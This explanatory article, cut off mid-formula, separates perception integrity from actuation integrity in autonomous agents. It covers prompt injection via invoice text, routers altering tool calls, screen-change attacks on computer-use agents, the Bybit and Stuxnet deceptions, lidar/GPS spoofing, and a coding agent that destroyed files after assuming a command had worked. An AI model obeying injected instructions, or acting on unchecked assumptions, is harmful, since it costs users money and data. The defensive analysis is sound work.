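# Separating perception integrity from actuation integrity in autonomous agents

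## What do perception integrity and actuation integrity mean?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and carrying it out, without a person approving each step. Examples include warehouse robots, drones and programs that pay a company's bills. Such an agent can do damage even when its reasoning is sound. Perception integrity is protection against a false picture of the world, such as when a drone's altimeter reads high or a delivery record is forged. Actuation integrity is protection against actions that the agent had no right to take or that someone altered between command and execution, which can happen even when its picture of the world is true. Whether engineers should secure the two separately depends on how closely an agent's perception and actions are linked.

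### The agent loop

The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described a fighter pilot's decisions as a repeating cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2025) applies the same cycle to AI agents. "Orient" means fitting a new observation into what one already believes, and many accounts treat it as part of deciding. AWS's *Key security concepts for agentic AI on AWS*, for instance, divides an agent's work into perceiving, reasoning and acting.

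In a robot, cameras and other sensors feed software that estimates where the robot is and what surrounds it. A planner then picks a movement and motors perform it. A software agent observes emails, database records and web pages. A large language model picks the next step, and the agent sends it as a request to another program. In both cases, the action changes the world the agent observes next, so an error can carry over into later observations. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) warn that manipulated observations can persist in an agent's memory and alter its later plans.

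Many software agents act by calling named tools. For example, a programmer supplies a function for paying invoices, and the agent fills in the invoice number, payee and amount. A computer-use agent instead operates ordinary software by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model receives a screenshot and replies with a bare request, such as a left click at coordinate 512, 742, counted in pixels from the top left corner. The developer's own program performs the click and returns the result. The model may also send a short batch of actions, such as click, type, take a screenshot. The typed text then goes into whatever the click selected, and the model gets no feedback until the batch ends.

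Such a command does not name the button, so software that checks a click must work out what lies under the pixel. When the agent makes a named tool call instead, the software can read the payee and the amount from the request. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a system for enforcing safety rules across both kinds of agent, checks each action after the agent produces it and before it is executed. The check uses the action's target, contents, channel and context as well as the command itself.

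### Three properties

Perception integrity means that no attacker or fault can make the agent's beliefs about the relevant facts differ from the truth by more than a stated amount. If x is the true value of a quantity and x̂ is the agent's estimate, the guarantee is |x̂ − x| ≤ ε. The designer fixes the tolerance ε in advance and specifies what the attacker can do. For a drone's altitude, ε might be half a metre. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a parcel has arrived, the estimate must be correct.

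This is a stricter requirement than "integrity" often is in computer security. Schneier's *The Age of Integrity* (2025) distinguishes a narrow sense of the word, that nobody has tampered with the data in transit or storage, from a broad one, that the data are correct from the moment of collection onwards. Baek and colleagues stay close to the narrow sense when they define "State and Knowledge Integrity" as protection of observations, memory and retrieved knowledge against unauthorised modification. Suppose a warehouse clerk with a valid login records a delivery that never came. No unauthorised modification has occurred, but perception integrity has failed for any agent that relies on the record, because the agent has a false picture of what happened.

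Actuation integrity means that the system carries out only authorised actions, and carries them out as issued. Either condition can fail while the other holds. For example, a bank may execute a payment exactly as ordered even though the agent had no right to order it, or an authorised payment may reach the bank with a different account number from the one the agent gave.

Binding is the link that makes an action apply to the same object, in the same state, that the agent observed when it chose the action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, a study of agents that use web browsers, put this formally. Bind(a, s) is the concrete element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. Let s_c be the state when the agent looked and s_u the state when its action takes effect. The agent is vulnerable when

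s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The page has changed, and the same command now refers to something else. The first condition alone is harmless. For example, a page can replace an advertisement in the margin without affecting the button the agent wants. The second condition covers changes to values as well as objects, so it includes a case where a "Buy" button stays in place but the price beside it rises.

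Binding is separate from both perception integrity and actuation integrity. When it fails, the agent's observation was true at the time, and its command was authorised and arrived intact. The failure is possible because choosing an action takes time, often seconds for a language model, and a web browser has no standard way to freeze a page meanwhile. Security engineers call this interval the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A sharper camera or a website without deceptive content would not close it. Perception integrity could be defined to include binding, by requiring the agent's picture to be true at the moment of action, but the gap would still need a different fix.

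### One invoice, four outcomes

Suppose a company lets an agent pay approved suppliers up to $500 per invoice, and expects the agent to pay only for goods that have arrived. An approved supplier sends a $420 invoice for paper. Payment firms are already preparing for arrangements like this. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that Visa, BILL, Billtrust and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys are piloting controls on agents' transactions.

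(a) All three properties hold if the paper arrives, the warehouse record shows it, the agent orders a $420 payment to the supplier's account, and the bank makes that payment.

(b) Suppose the paper never came, but a false record lists it as delivered. The agent pays. The supplier is on the list, the sum is under the limit, and the bank does what the agent ordered. Only perception integrity has failed, and inspecting the payment won't reveal the failure, because the payment is identical to the correct one. Somebody has to check the stockroom, which is an old commercial control. *Commercial Security*, a set of Cambridge notes, explains that the Clark-Wilson model of business security starts from the idea that a firm's records represent something physical, so staff can count the stock and compare it with the computer's figure.

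(c) In the third outcome, the paper has arrived and the agent's information is correct, but someone alters the payment command. If the new payee is a stranger, the approved list stops the payment. If the attacker only raises the amount from $420 to $490, the payment passes both the list and the limit, and only faithful execution has failed. The usual control is an approval that is valid for one payment only. European payment rules call this dynamic linking. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the approval code must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either voids it. For an agent, the system would have to generate the code before the attacker can alter the command.

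Alteration of this kind already happens. Many agents reach their language model through a router, a third-party service that forwards requests to several model providers. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) examined 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones, about 2 per cent of the sample, injected malicious code into tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the agent's software cannot, from its own side, distinguish the provider's exact response from a substitute.

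(d) In the last outcome, a computer-use agent takes a screenshot of a payment form that shows the $420 invoice and decides to click "Pay". While the model is working, the form refreshes, and the same button now pays a $460 invoice from another approved supplier whose goods have not arrived. The click lands on exactly the pixel the agent chose, but binding has failed because the button no longer pays the invoice the agent saw. Checking the form again just before the click would have caught the change. Jiang and colleagues automate this check with software that watches the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a hundred milliseconds.

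An approval tied to the intended payee and amount would also have blocked the wrong invoice. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, ties approvals to online purchases in this way. The merchant signs a description of the purchase, and the permission to pay contains a cryptographic hash of that description, a short fingerprint that changes if the description does. A payment for anything else fails the check. However, AP2 does not check how much paper was delivered, so a payment for the undelivered goods would pass.

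### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison named in 2022, means placing text or images in an agent's inputs to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, an invoice could include an instruction to pay at once and skip the warehouse check. The attack works because a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data in the same form and can mistake one for the other.

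An agent that obeys the line may believe nothing false about the delivery. It has read the line correctly but mistaken it for an order. The attack enters through perception and does harm through action, but the mistake is in the agent's decision, which neither definition quite covers. Baek and colleagues address it with a separate property, "Interaction and Trust Integrity", which requires the agent to treat each instruction according to who issued it and with what authority. An attacker can also supply false facts instead of commands. This is state corruption, and it does make the agent's picture of the world wrong. A dishonest router needs neither method, because it can change a harmless answer after the model has produced it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) contrasts this with prompt injection, which influences what the model decides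 to produce.

### For and against separation

Perception integrity and actuation integrity can be treated as separate problems because they involve different attacks and defences. Forging a delivery record takes access to the warehouse system, directly or through an accomplice, while changing a payment order takes a position between the agent and the bank. The essay *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, recommends protecting incoming data with authenticated sources, signed sensor readings and comparisons across several input channels. Payment orders need spending limits, approved lists and signatures. Different people in a company usually run these defences, and they can test them separately. To test actuation integrity, an engineer sends an order without involving the AI, changes one digit on the way and checks whether the bank refuses it. To test perception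 integrity, the engineer plants a false delivery record and checks whether money leaves the account.

Separation also guarantees some protection when the agent is deceived. If the bank enforces the limit and the list, even a completely fooled agent can lose at most $500 on an invoice, and only to an approved supplier. AP2 relies on the same logic. It treats an AI shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code, with no language model, to verify each permission. This protection matters more now because, as Arzu Abbasova argues in RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), a fraudster has to fool only the AI and no longer the person who uses it.

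AWS takes the division furthest. It says in its guidance that the perception and action layers "can largely rely on conventional security frameworks", such as those firms already use for microservices, and that the new difficulty is in the reasoning layer, where a model's output is probabilistic. This is persuasive for action but much less so for perception. Conventional controls can establish who wrote the delivery record and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the paper arrived. AWS also lists prompt injection among the threats to perception, and Schneier and Raghavan think that problem may be unsolvable in today's language models.

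The objection to separation is that whether an action is right depends on facts. The company wanted its agent to pay for paper that had arrived, and the rule allowing payments of up to $500 to approved suppliers was a stand-in that a bank could check. Suppose the company adds a requirement that the goods have been delivered. The bank can check the supplier and the amount against its own files, but it must consult the warehouse record to confirm delivery, and the forgery that fooled the agent fools the bank too. A camera at the loading dock would give the bank its own evidence, but then somebody has to protect the camera. A permission rule is independent of perception only to the extent that it depends on facts the checker already holds securely.

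Few of the facts that matter for robots are of that kind. Whether a robot arm may swing depends on who is standing beside it, so Baek and colleagues list physical safety as a separate property that authorisation cannot establish. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) notes that planning and control rely on what the machine perceives, so an error in perception can lead directly to dangerous movement.

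Google's map of agent risks, *Focus on Agents*, shows the same tension. It draws perception, the reasoning core and the tools as separate components, but it lists mistakes in "environment sensing" among the causes of "rogue actions", meaning unintended actions by an agent. The three controls it lists for agents are user approval, minimal permissions and a log of what the agent does. These govern or record the agent's conduct, and none would have led anyone to check the stockroom. A user asked to approve the $420 payment would see the same false record as the agent.

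Schneier and Raghavan sort the dangers by stage. They put sensor spoofing (false signals that a sensor accepts as real) and prompt injection under "observe", and the hijacking of actions under "act". They call for input, processing and output integrity, but they doubt that anyone can secure an agent one stage at a time, because each tool call implicitly trusts every stage before it. They see integrity as a choice of architecture rather than a feature to add.

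A more radical objection comes from the enactive school of cognitive science, which holds that perceiving consists in understanding how one's own actions change what one senses. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes mainstream AI for treating perception as a stage that comes before action. This view of the mind is compatible with separate safeguards, since a bank can enforce a spending limit whatever perception turns out to be. But it does fit computer-use agents, which take screenshots, scroll and zoom by issuing commands through the same channel as clicks. Anyone who can alter an agent's commands can therefore also choose what it looks at. A malicious router can do more, because the screenshots also return through it, so it can falsify both the payment command and the screenshot of the result.

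## Which real failures began with a false observation?

Failures like the payment for paper that never arrived have happened in aviation, finance and everyday computing. In each case, a person or machine had the authority to act and the action was carried out as ordered, but it was based on false information. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor gave wrong readings of the airflow. Attackers robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by falsifying what a screen displayed. In a much smaller accident in 2025, an AI agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, is a mixed case because it both altered commands and falsified readings.

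Which defence works depends on what made the observation false. Comparing a broken sensor with a second one will usually expose the fault. An attacker can defeat that comparison by falsifying both sensors, or avoid it by falsifying a channel that nobody compares. Stale information was once true, so it can come from an honest source with a valid signature, and detecting it requires a new observation or an expiry date.

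### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs, and in both a single sensor gave a false reading of the angle of attack. This is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

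The reading fed an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains in its return-to-service review that the MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Close to a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It was active only in manual flight with the flaps up.

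Neither aircraft was near a stall, but the false reading indicated that it was, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with an electric trim switch. When they released the switch, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved. The cycle could repeat for as long as the false reading lasted, until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator alone.

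The sensors had gone wrong for different reasons. On the Lion Air aircraft, a replacement sensor had a calibration error from an earlier repair. The repair shop missed it, and investigators could not establish that anyone had properly tested the sensor when installing it. The Indonesian investigators' report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), says that the aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight, but that the defect entry afterwards was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the sensor was damaged, and the cause is disputed. Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that the sensor's manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, thought a bird had most likely snapped off the vane, and reproduced the resulting data in wind tunnels. The Ethiopian investigators' draft mentioned the Collins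 report but gave no details.

MCAS had passed the checks that applied to it. The original safety analysis rated the function as non-hazardous, so a single sensor was acceptable, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. An international review panel later found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function during certification (AVweb, *Review Panel*). The cockpit was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

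Actuation integrity, as defined earlier, held throughout. Boeing had given MCAS the authority to move the stabiliser, and the stabiliser moved as commanded, so a security check on the command path would have found nothing wrong.

The false reading was only part of the explanation. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* lists the aircraft's design and certification and Boeing's training material among the contributing factors in the Ethiopian findings, and notes that the Ethiopian report does not address crew actions. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2023), objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance. This disagreement affects how much we can expect of people as a last check. Without waiting for it to be settled, the FAA required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

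The repair changed both observation and authority. The new software compares the two sensors and stops MCAS from using a reading when the two differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The disagreement warning is now standard. The sensor's repair manual includes a final independent calibration check, and operators had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it flew again. MCAS also has less authority. It may now activate only once per episode of high angle of attack, and the pilots' trim switches no longer reset it. The software also stops MCAS once the stabiliser passes a set position, so the pilots keep enough elevator control to manoeuvre.

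Neither the sensor comparison nor the limits on MCAS would be enough alone. With only two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is false, so it can only switch MCAS off. This is tolerable because the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules in tests with and without MCAS. An aircraft that needed the function to stay in the air would not have this option. The comparison would also miss an error that affected both sensors equally, in which case only the limits on MCAS would protect the aircraft.

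### The theft from Bybit

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took virtual assets worth about $1.5 billion from Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The assets were in a cold wallet, meaning Bybit kept the keys offline. A program on the Ethereum blockchain controlled the wallet and released funds only if three authorised people signed. The company Safe supplied both the program and the website the signers used to operate it.

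Attackers altered the website Bybit's staff were using, so the staff thought they were making a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's explanation that the attackers compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked login sessions for Safe's cloud servers, which let them bypass multi-factor authentication. According to DL News, a forensic investigation by the security firm Sygnia had traced the malicious code to Safe's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's.

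Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the altered script did:

1. It checked whether the wallet belonged to Bybit, and otherwise left the site working normally.
2. It saved a copy of the genuine transfer and put a different transaction in its place.
3. It sent the substitute to the signer's hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing key.
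4. After the signer approved, it put the genuine details back beside the new signature, so that the next signer would again see an ordinary transfer.

The substitute used an operation called delegatecall, which runs another program's code with the power to change the wallet's own stored data. The attackers had named the function it ran "transfer", like the standard function for sending tokens, and set the amount to zero. The function replaced the stored address of the program that governed the wallet with the address of the attackers' own program. The attackers could then empty the wallet without further signatures.

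Every automatic check succeeded. The wallet's program confirmed that the signatures were valid for the exact transaction it was about to carry out. The web address was also genuine. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said that the site displayed the correct address and data. He admitted that he hadn't checked the transaction on the hardware wallet before signing.

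A careful look at the device might have prevented the theft, since the field for the type of operation contained a 1 where an ordinary transfer has a 0. But the rest was a long string of characters that people cannot read, and some devices would not have shown even that much. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) gives two reasons why the signers could not see what they were approving: this "blind signing" and the altered interface. The 1 might not have looked alarming either, since Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had deliberately used the same kind of operation in January.

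Whether this was a failure of perception or of actuation depends on what counts as the command. If the command is the transfer that the signers saw and meant to approve, actuation failed, because the script altered the transfer on its way to the hardware wallet. If the command is the signed transaction, the blockchain executed it correctly and the fault lay in what the signers saw. The wallet's program could use only the second definition, because it received signatures and had no access to anyone's screen or intentions. A check made after signing therefore could not have caught the substitution by comparing the command with its execution.

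Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials, closing the route the attackers had used. It also appears to have changed its servers to reject any proposal whose signature does not match the accompanying transaction, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the servers now do this. That check would have caught the script when it restored the genuine details, but it does not make the signer's screen trustworthy. An attacker who controls the page can still submit the substitute transaction with a matching signature and change what the page displays to the other signers.

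Rivas and colleagues recommend further improvements to both observation and limits on authority. Hardware wallets that display readable transactions would improve what signers observe. To limit authority, a simpler wallet program could handle the transfers Bybit needed without allowing delegatecall, and an internal service could check transactions against fixed policies. The restriction on delegatecall is especially attractive because it requires no knowledge of the outside world. The wallet's program could have detected the forbidden operation in the transaction itself, even though all three signers were deceived.

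### Stuxnet's two attacks

Stuxnet made two attacks on different equipment at the Natanz enrichment plant. People often describe them as a single attack that broke centrifuges while operators watched a recording of normal readings. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes, and industrial computers called controllers operate the valves and motors.

The earlier attack targeted the valves. Someone submitted a copy of the code to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no one understood it at the time. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the code waited for the plant to reach a steady state, which could take about 30 days. It then took 21 snapshots of the sensor readings, one second apart, and replayed them while it closed valves on most of the centrifuges. It left the valves open in the stage where gas entered, so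 gas kept flowing in and pressure built up. The attack was designed to raise the pressure to five times its normal level, at which the gas could solidify.

The control consultant Ralph Langner explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the plant's legitimate control program kept running throughout the deception, but it received the recorded readings and its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens and any automatic alarms used the same recording.

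One part of this attack fits the pattern of a correct decision based on a false observation. Each stage had its own pressure controller, which was supposed to open an exhaust valve if the pressure rose too high. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the attackers changed the sensors' calibration settings so that any pressure read as normal. The controller would then have kept the valve shut, as it should at normal pressure, without the attackers needing to alter its command.

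The later attack, which researchers discovered in 2010, targeted the motors. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* reports that the malware waited until the motors had been running between 807 and 1,210 hertz for about 13 days, then set them to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. Roughly 27 days later, it slowed them to 2 hertz and then returned them to 1,064 hertz. Langner gives the high and low speeds as 84,600 and 120 revolutions per minute, compared with a normal speed of 63,000.

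Symantec and Langner disagree about how this version hid itself. Symantec says that Stuxnet again used a recording, storing the earlier motor frequencies and playing them back to the monitoring software through altered functions on the Windows computer. Langner calls it a common misconception that the speed attack replayed recorded inputs, and says the code suspended the legitimate control program, which then stopped updating the speeds in the controller's memory. Any monitoring screen that read this memory would have shown the last normal values, which would have looked right because the speed is normally constant. The two accounts concern different places, the Windows computer and the controller, but they agree that a monitoring screen would have shown normal speeds. Langner is unsure whether Natanz used that monitoring software for its motors.

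Symantec and the Langner Group had earlier disagreed about the valve attack too. The later version of Stuxnet still contained code for it, which Symantec believed the attackers had deliberately disabled. The Langner Group found this implausible in *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011). By 2013 Langner agreed that the later version no longer ran the valve code, and Symantec had identified the older variant, which contained the complete code. The 21-second recording was therefore part of the valve attack, and the large changes of speed were part of the later attack.

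In both Stuxnet attacks, unauthorised commands caused the main damage, while false readings kept people and alarms from intervening. Control theorists call this combination a covert attack. Unlike the 737 MAX accidents, then, Stuxnet did not begin with a false observation. An independent observation could still have exposed the speed attack. Langner points out that staff in the hall should have been able to hear the centrifuges slow almost to a halt if they had taken off their ear protection.

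A limit protects equipment from a compromised controller only if the controller cannot change it. Each motor's power supply had a maximum-frequency setting that limited the motor's speed, but the controller could change that setting over the plant's network, and Stuxnet raised it to 1,410 hertz.

The actual harm is uncertain. McDonald and colleagues do not know whether the valve attack succeeded. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's programme back by two years, but warns that nobody knows how many controllers it infected and that the centrifuge trouble reported in 2009 could have had another cause. Many organisations responded by disconnecting networks, running antivirus software and installing security patches. Langner regards the emphasis on these fixes as a sign that people had not understood the attack. The fixes may help to keep intruders out, but they do not give operators a reading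 independent of the controller or restrict what the controller can order.

### Facts that nobody checked again

An agent can act on a false belief about its environment without an attacker or a broken sensor. In July 2025 a product manager who posts as Anuraag published a first-hand account of losing files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent for programming. Anuraag had asked it to move a folder's contents into a new folder. The agent issued a command to create the new folder, assumed that the command had worked, and started moving files to a folder that did not exist.

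On Windows, a command to move a file into a missing folder can instead rename the file to the folder's intended name. According to Anuraag's reconstruction, each file took that name and overwrote the one before it, so only the last survived. The user had requested the move, the agent had permission to make it, and the computer carried out the commands as written. Anuraag recommends that an agent check the disk after every command that changes it, to confirm that the change happened.

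This was a perception failure, because the agent had never observed the folder. It looks a little like a binding failure, since the command had a different effect from the one the agent expected, but in a binding failure the state changes after the agent observes it. Freezing the disk while the agent was thinking would not have prevented this failure.

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed about 120 children, may be a far deadlier case of outdated information. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports the company's response that there is no evidence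 its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Until it does, outsiders cannot say with confidence which information was out of date, who relied on it, or what checks the strike passed.

### Why the cases give no rate

These cases prove that a harmful action can pass every check on authority. Because they were chosen for being famous or for fitting the pattern, they do not show how often this happens, or whether false observations cause more harm than stolen passwords and altered commands. Answering those questions would require a sample of all failures of autonomous systems, collected without regard to cause, and some measure of how many actions went well.

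Some kinds of failure are also much easier to notice. Governments investigate airliner crashes, and the Bybit theft left traces on a public blockchain. But an attack that deceives the people watching a machine may leave nothing to investigate. Langner suspects that Stuxnet's valve attack might never have been discovered if the attackers had not followed it with a more conspicuous version that still contained the old code. A count of crashes would also leave out near misses, such as the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had similar trouble but landed safely.

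Even with a complete list of incidents, two careful researchers could reach quite different totals, because classifying incidents takes judgement. The Bybit theft counts as a failure of perception or of actuation depending on which step one treats as the command, and Stuxnet belongs under both.

### Comparing the repairs

The 737 MAX is the only case with well-documented fixes to both observation and authority. In the Bybit and lost-files cases, some of the most relevant changes are recommendations.

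| Case | Cause of the false picture | Observation | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Sensor fault | Two sensors compared, warning made standard, calibration checked | One activation per episode, stabiliser movement capped |
| Bybit | Attack on the signing website | Servers match signatures to transactions; readable device displays recommended | Simpler wallet program and policy checks recommended |
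| Stuxnet | Attack on readings and commands | Common later fixes aimed at intrusion | Common later fixes aimed at intrusion |
| Gemini CLI | Unchecked assumption | A check after every change recommended | No change recommended in the account |

The FAA's requirements help explain why Boeing had to repair both. One was that a single false reading must not trigger MCAS. Another was that pilots must still be able to control the aircraft if MCAS was wrongly triggered anyway. The second requirement would have been unnecessary if the new sensor comparison could be trusted completely.

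The limit on MCAS still depends on an observation, because the computer needs the stabiliser's position to stop it at the right point. But it does not need the angle-of-attack reading, which was wrong in both accidents. The limit therefore only partly separates action from perception, and the same was possible in some of the other cases. A ban on delegatecall would not have depended on what Bybit's signers saw. If the Gemini agent's move command had been unable to overwrite files, the agent would not have needed to know whether the folder existed. The first file would have been renamed, and the second move would have failed.

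## How are robots' sensors deceived?

The angle-of-attack sensors on the two 737 MAX aircraft gave false readings by accident, but an attacker can cause false readings on purpose, often without breaking into any computer. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as light, sound or radio waves, so anyone who can change that quantity at the sensor can change the reading. *Secure Perception*, from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, calls these "field attacks" and points out that they work even when a control system's software, data and networks are secure.

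### Before the signal becomes data

Inside a digital sensor, a transducer turns a physical quantity into a small voltage. Circuits amplify and filter the voltage, and a converter samples it and turns each sample into a number. Encryption and digital signatures protect only the numbers. If an attacker shines a laser into a camera, the false light is already part of the voltage when the converter samples it. The camera can sign an accurate record of the light that reached its chip, and the robot's computer will correctly confirm that nobody has changed the record since.

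Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, a study of attacks on robot arms, treat this as a sum. For a single pixel at a single moment, it comes to:

I = S + A

Here, I is the light the camera records, S is the light from the scene, and A is the light the attacker adds. The computer receives only the total, so signing sensor readings protects against an intruder on the robot's network but not against someone outside shining a laser at the camera. To separate S from A, the computer needs more information, such as a reading from another sensor or a rule about how real objects move.

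### Satellites, lasers, sound and signs

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, and the civilian format is public, so a nearby transmitter can send stronger imitations. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, describes "carry-off" attacks, in which the imitations gradually overpower the genuine signals and then shift the calculated position away from the true one. Jamming, which drowns out the signals, is easier to notice because the receiver can no longer calculate its position.

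A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections, which produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker's laser can imitate reflections to add points where there is no object, or overwrite real reflections so that an object disappears. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best removal attacks erase almost every point across an 80-degree field of view.

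Drones sense their rotation and acceleration with microscopic moving parts. Each part has a resonant frequency, and sound at that frequency shakes it, so the sensor registers a movement that never happened. Some cameras use the same kind of sensor to steady the picture. Ultrasound can make such a camera compensate for shaking that isn't happening, which blurs the image. Zhang and colleagues consider these attacks hard to carry out because they need close range and precise aim, and background noise or shielding can spoil them.

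Attackers can deceive a robot without a transmitter by altering the signs it sees. A sticker with a carefully computed pattern can make recognition software miss a stop sign or mistake it for something else. The camera records the sticker accurately, but the software misinterprets the image, so better camera hardware would not help. Perception integrity has still failed, because the car's picture of the road lacks a stop sign that is there.

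### Spoofing at sea

In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) opens with the grounding, then covers a Georgia Tech study of spoofing. The article is not an accident investigation, and RNTF is a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, so the article cannot establish how much spoofing contributed to the grounding.

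Other reports suggest that navigation interference is a practical concern for shipping. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe seven ships that reported trouble by radio as they approached the port of Long Beach late on 29 January 2026. Goward also heads RNTF, so this article is not independent confirmation. However, Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports that the British government has also advised the maritime sector to plan for disruption to satellite navigation and practise using alternatives.

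A ship's crew can check the satellite position against the radar, the depth of the water and the view from the bridge, but an autonomous vessel makes only the comparisons its designers built in.

### From a false point to a crash

A false reading does no harm until it changes how a machine moves. Zhang and colleagues trace the steps in between by drawing a "System Error Propagation Graph" for each attack. The nodes stand for the attack, the errors it causes in each part of the vehicle's software, and the physical result. Each connection is labeled with the condition under which one error leads to the next. The researchers also use the graphs to grade errors by how precisely the attacker controls them, how many successive sensor frames they last, and how close to the vehicle they appear.

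Suppose an attacker uses laser pulses to create a ghost car on the road ahead of a self-driving car. For the car to brake, several things have to happen:

1. The lidar software classifies the false points as a vehicle.
2. The ghost survives sensor fusion, the step that combines the lidar with the cameras. The cameras show an empty road, so the lidar must dominate the combined result.
3. The ghost appears in enough frames for the tracking software to treat it as a moving object.
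4. The prediction software extends the ghost's path and finds that it will soon be in the car's way.
5. The planner responds to the predicted conflict by braking hard.

A fake object directly in front of the car would make it brake without any prediction. But faking an object within about five metres of a modern lidar is difficult, because nearby objects reflect many points and the attacker has to imitate them all. A moving fake object at medium range is easier to produce, and the car's own prediction software then treats it as an immediate danger.

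Hard braking leads to a collision only if another vehicle is following too closely. Hiding a real obstacle from the sensors can lead to a crash more directly, but the attacker has to keep it hidden because tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection. An attack on a stop sign matters only where ignoring the sign is dangerous.

Details of the software can also stop an error. Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, smooths the paths of objects before predicting where they will go, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. An attack that tries to make a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore fail in Apollo, even if it worked on the prediction model alone.

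Small errors can also cause more serious ones. In experiments on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues shifted a car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the prediction software wrongly suggested that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. In another test, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the combined camera and lidar system missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. No car was being driven in these tests, so they don't show whether the errors would cause crashes.

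The graphs are qualitative and give no probability of a collision. Their most useful result may be that, of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, the original researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. A high success rate against a single sensor is therefore weak evidence of the danger to a car that has several.

### SLAMSpoof

SLAMSpoof is a good example because its measured errors are large, although its target used only lidar. Nagata and colleagues attacked localisation, the process by which a vehicle works out where it is. Lidar localisation looks for the position and orientation that best line up the latest scan with a map. This is easy between buildings, where there are landmarks in every direction and losing a few makes little difference. In an open area, the position in one direction may depend on a single cluster of landmarks.

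The researchers built a vulnerability score from this idea. They calculate a matrix

H = Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ

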